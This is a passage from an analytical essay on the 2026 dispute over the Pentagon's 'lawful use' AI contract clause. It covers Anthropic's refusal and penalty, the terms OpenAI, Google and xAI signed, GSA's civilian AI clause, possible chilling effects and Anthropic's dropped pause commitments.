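| r (share courts remove) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B (gains from refusing) | 100 | 2 |
| **C (expected cost)** | **150** | **18** |

For the large company, the penalty adds 0.5 × 0.2 × $2 billion, or $200 million, and C comes to 0.75 percent of a year's revenue. The small company's C is much lower in dollars but equals 18 percent of its revenue. Its r is lower in the table because its cash and customers may not last until a court rules. Even with the large company's r of 0.8, refusing would cost the small company $12 million.

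These averages don't show how bad the worst case is. If the large company refuses, it ends up $50 million ahead without a penalty and $350 million behind with one, a loss it can survive. The small company loses $8 million without a penalty and $28 million with one, and the larger loss might put it out of business.

Without any chance of punishment, refusing would cost L − B. The threat of punishment therefore changes the decision only for a company whose V lies between L − B and C, which for the small company is between $8 million and $18 million. If the small company valued the restriction at $5 million, it would sign even without the threat, and if it valued the restriction at $30 million, it would refuse despite the threat.

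Nobody knows the values of q, r or B, but Anthropic's experience must have changed other companies' estimates of them. Before February 2026, a developer could reasonably have put q close to zero, since Google left Project Maven without any formal penalty. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic, and such an example works by raising other companies' estimates of q. Judge Lin's judgment raised r for boycotts and government-wide bans, while the D.C. Circuit lowered it for exclusion from Pentagon work. Anthropic's growth suggests that P is smaller than it looked in March, at least for a company with mostly private customers.

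The value of q also depends on what other developers do. If all the leading developers had refused the clause in the same week, the Pentagon could not have excluded them all without giving up the best models. Once most of them have signed, it can replace the next one that refuses. That company then has very little bargaining power, but it isn't necessarily more likely to be punished, since the older cases suggest that a customer with alternatives has less reason to be angry.

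### Who signed, and when

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies had agreed to put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). The companies were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection.

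Some of these companies had no restriction to give up. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) describes Amazon and Microsoft as providing infrastructure, and SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as providing the models. In a July letter asking Hegseth about the agreements, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. That leaves OpenAI, Google and xAI as the companies most comparable to Anthropic.

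Of xAI, OpenAI and Google, only Google had time to study the penalty on Anthropic before deciding to sign an agreement. News of xAI's agreement came out on February 23, four days before President Trump's order, so the penalty cannot have caused it. OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, when the industry had known of Hegseth's threats against Anthropic for several days. Google signed in the spring, but it had withdrawn its pledge on weapons a year earlier.

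### What OpenAI's contract says

OpenAI's terms are much better known than the others' because the company published the main passages. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": OpenAI will not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two are close to the restrictions Anthropic refused to drop. But the contract also lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic rejected.

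The passage on weapons adds little to existing rules. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren wrote that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate.

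OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later secretary could not weaken the limits by rewriting a directive. The published wording supports this most clearly on testing, where it cites the directive by date. The sentence about human control gives no date, so a government lawyer could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

The first version of the contract was just as weak on surveillance. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of existing laws, so a program under some legal constraint would probably have been allowed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that this wording left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

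OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on stronger language about surveillance within days. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported on March 3 that the change followed a "widespread backlash", that Altman had approached Emil Michael, and that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new text. Under that text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking through personal data bought from commercial sources.

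The addition about commercial data is the most likely to set a limit beyond what the law requires. Warren wrote that the department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information, and a ban on using OpenAI's models to track people through such data would rule out much of what worried Anthropic. But the new text begins "Consistent with applicable laws". A court could read those words as background to a real prohibition, or as limiting the prohibition to what the law already forbids.

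The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. An analyst who searches foreigners' messages and collects Americans' messages along the way may not be deliberately monitoring any American. Warren asked Hegseth whether the eight contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance. OpenAI also reported that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, but officials who believe that could approve any program their lawyers considered legal and sincerely say it was not mass domestic surveillance.

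The amendment came with one limit that is easier to check. OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the company's services without a new agreement. In a post quoted by Townhall, Altman described the requirement as "a follow-on modification to our contract", which sounds easier to obtain than a new agreement. The changes did not persuade The Intercept (2026), which wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week only raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

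### How OpenAI could enforce its limits

OpenAI argues that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It has a point about enforcement, because Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov and depends entirely on the contract. OpenAI delivers its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, which it can update, and has security-cleared staff working with the department. If an analyst fed millions of Americans' records into the system, OpenAI might notice.

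It is less clear whether OpenAI could then stop the analyst. The company says it has full discretion over its safety software and could end the contract if the government violated the terms. But if the analyst's use were lawful and the surveillance clause did not cover it, blocking it would conflict with OpenAI's promise to allow all lawful purposes.

The cloud requirement also limits autonomous weapons, though perhaps less completely than OpenAI claims. The company says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. That is true of a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. But a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle take instructions from a model in a data center, and only the contract and OpenAI's own software would prevent that.

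Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. He wrote the memo before the surveillance amendment, and OpenAI had just taken his customer. His description fits the weapons clause better than it fits the technical controls.

OpenAI's controls make the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic harder to understand. OpenAI has more opportunity to interfere with an operation than Anthropic had, because it runs and updates safety software on a live service. The Pentagon evidently accepted that risk from OpenAI, which had agreed to its clause. OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer and said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

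### Google, xAI and the question of other refusals

Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News. Curry reports that xAI's agreement allows "any lawful use". Any exceptions for surveillance or weapons in either contract could be as weak as OpenAI's clause on weapons or stronger than anything Anthropic asked for. Warren complained that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no details of the agreements beyond the permission for lawful use.

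She raised two unsettled questions: whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic in February. If it had, the other companies' signatures would be weaker evidence of fear, since they would have accepted a better deal than Anthropic was offered.

Warren also asked whether the Pentagon had negotiated with any other AI company and failed to reach agreement. This is the most important question for deterrence, but outsiders can't easily answer it, because a company that quietly declined would have good reason not to say so. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that his other suppliers had "never raised" its concerns. Four days later OpenAI published the same two red lines and wrote that several other leading developers generally shared them. Perhaps those companies had the same concerns but did not press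 them with Hegseth, or perhaps he exaggerated to make Anthropic feel alone.

### The attempt to extend the clause to civilian agencies

A developer that objected to the Pentagon's terms could still sell to civilian agencies, unless they adopted the same terms. In March 2026, GSA proposed nearly the same terms in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It would have barred the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies" and overridden any conflicting company policy.

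The draft had two exceptions. Companies would have had to turn off software that enforced their own policies, but they would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals that came from training might have survived. An agency and a supplier could also have agreed to change the license for a particular order. A developer could have kept a restriction this way, but it would have needed the agency's consent for each order, and the agency could have bought from someone else.

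This clause could have hurt Anthropic more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. It would have covered work such as benefits processing and medical research, where the company's limits on weapons were irrelevant but its policies on surveillance and many other uses would no longer have applied. It would also have raised L in the model for every developer, because any developer that refused the clause would have risked losing the whole civilian market.

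GSA narrowed the license after companies objected. Its June revision limited the license to the purposes of each contract, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). After receiving more than 75 further comments, GSA issued a final version that took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes many changes but does not mention a return of the broad license.

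The final clause still gives the government considerable power. It takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a bulletin from the law firm Wiley. Its effect on a developer's restrictions depends on how broadly each contract defines the work. The government may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed performance problems. An agency that dislikes a restriction can now stop using the model without calling its maker a security risk. That response is much more proportionate and much harder to challenge in court.

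However, one provision requires suppliers to tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. At least in its paperwork, GSA treats some built-in limits as things a customer wants.

Companies got the license removed by objecting together in public comments before any of them had a contract at stake. This cost them far less than Anthropic's refusal cost Anthropic, and the government could hardly have punished them all. GSA and Anthropic announced their expanded agreement eight days after the final clause took effect, so Anthropic evidently found civilian terms it could accept.

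### Evidence of a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when seeing someone punished for lawful speech or conduct discourages others from it. Anthropic's punishment could have discouraged several things, and the evidence for each is different.

The evidence of deterrence is strongest for speech. To win a First Amendment ruling from Lin, Anthropic had to show that the measures would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing to speak, and the government did not dispute that they would. Lin relied partly on a brief by 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned of the same effect. But because the legal test concerns how an ordinary person would react, she did not have to find that any particular person had stopped speaking, or that any developer had given up a use restriction.

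The 38 employees publicly supported a company the president had just denounced, which counts somewhat against their own claim. It doesn't refute the claim, because there would be no record of colleagues who agreed but decided not to sign, and employees speaking for themselves risk less than a company with federal contracts.

TechNet and three other trade associations warned of a different danger, predicting that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk, since an agency could turn a disagreement over contract terms into a security designation. A company that stopped selling to the government for this reason would keep its restrictions and give up the customer. The penalty might even lead more companies to keep their restrictions, though without publicly refusing the government.

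The associations filed their brief on April 22, and nine days later the Pentagon announced its eight agreements, so fear had not driven away the largest suppliers. The prediction may still be right about small companies, for which the model gives a much higher relative cost. The announcements can't settle this, because they would not show a startup that had decided never to bid on a defense contract.

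Accepting the clause also appears to have hurt OpenAI. Its employees publicly questioned the deal, and some ChatGPT users canceled their accounts and moved to Claude, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. Within days, OpenAI reopened the subject that had got Anthropic banned and obtained stricter wording from the Pentagon. It also told the government that Anthropic should not carry the supply chain label. OpenAI would probably not have done either if the penalty had frightened developers into silence.

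For the next company, this backlash belongs in B, because a developer that refuses avoids it. Anthropic's growth may belong there too, though demand for its coding tools explains most of it. An executive who saw a competitor defy the president and prosper might reasonably worry less about doing the same, but would also have to ask whether their own product was as hard to give up as Claude.

### Why companies might have signed anyway

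Anthropic's main rivals accepted the clause, but that doesn't show that the threat deterred them. In the model, a company that values a restriction at less than L − B signs even if q is zero, and several of these companies seemed to be in that position before the ultimatum. xAI's public terms had no section on surveillance or weapons, and Google and OpenAI had already loosened theirs.

The business was also attractive. By May, more than 1.3 million Pentagon employees had used the department's AI tools, according to its announcement. A supplier whose model they learned to use could expect further sales. Anthropic's removal made signing more valuable because its share of the classified work was now available to competitors. Warren cited a report that officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections, so the other companies added to the pressure on Anthropic by signing,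 whatever their reasons.

Some executives may also have thought accepting was right. OpenAI wrote that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting the technology, and that the only good way forward was close collaboration between AI developers and the democratic process. On this view, elected officials rather than companies should decide which lawful operations to carry out. A developer that believes this may not value the restriction at all.

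OpenAI is the most plausible example of a company that was at least partly deterred. It said it shared Anthropic's two red lines, so it presumably valued them, yet it signed its Pentagon contract on the day the government punished Anthropic for keeping them. It also said it wanted to "de-escalate" the conflict between the Pentagon and American developers, which suggests that the conflict affected its decision. But OpenAI had other reasons to want the contract, and it seems to have believed that its technical controls protected the red lines better than Anthropic's contract did. Without a record of its internal discussions, it is impossible to say which of these reasons was decisive.

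### Anthropic's dropped pause commitments

In February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon's clause, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development in certain circumstances even if its competitors continued.

One explanation, based on the model, is that Anthropic could afford to keep the two restrictions but not to pause, even if it sincerely valued both commitments. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and few private customers had any reason to object to the restrictions. A pause would have affected every customer, and because leads in model quality fade so quickly, stopping for even part of a year could have cost Anthropic many times what it lost at the Pentagon.

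Cost may not have been the only reason. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous models slightly later and from less careful companies. So even someone who doesn't care about Anthropic's profits could object that pausing alone achieves little. The objection is weaker against the use restrictions. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, but Anthropic believed that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and refusing to supply it prevented the risk of Claude failing in one, whatever other companies sold.

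Other developers could reasonably conclude from both decisions that a fast-growing company can afford a restriction that affects a few customers, and that a promise to slow down is much harder to keep.
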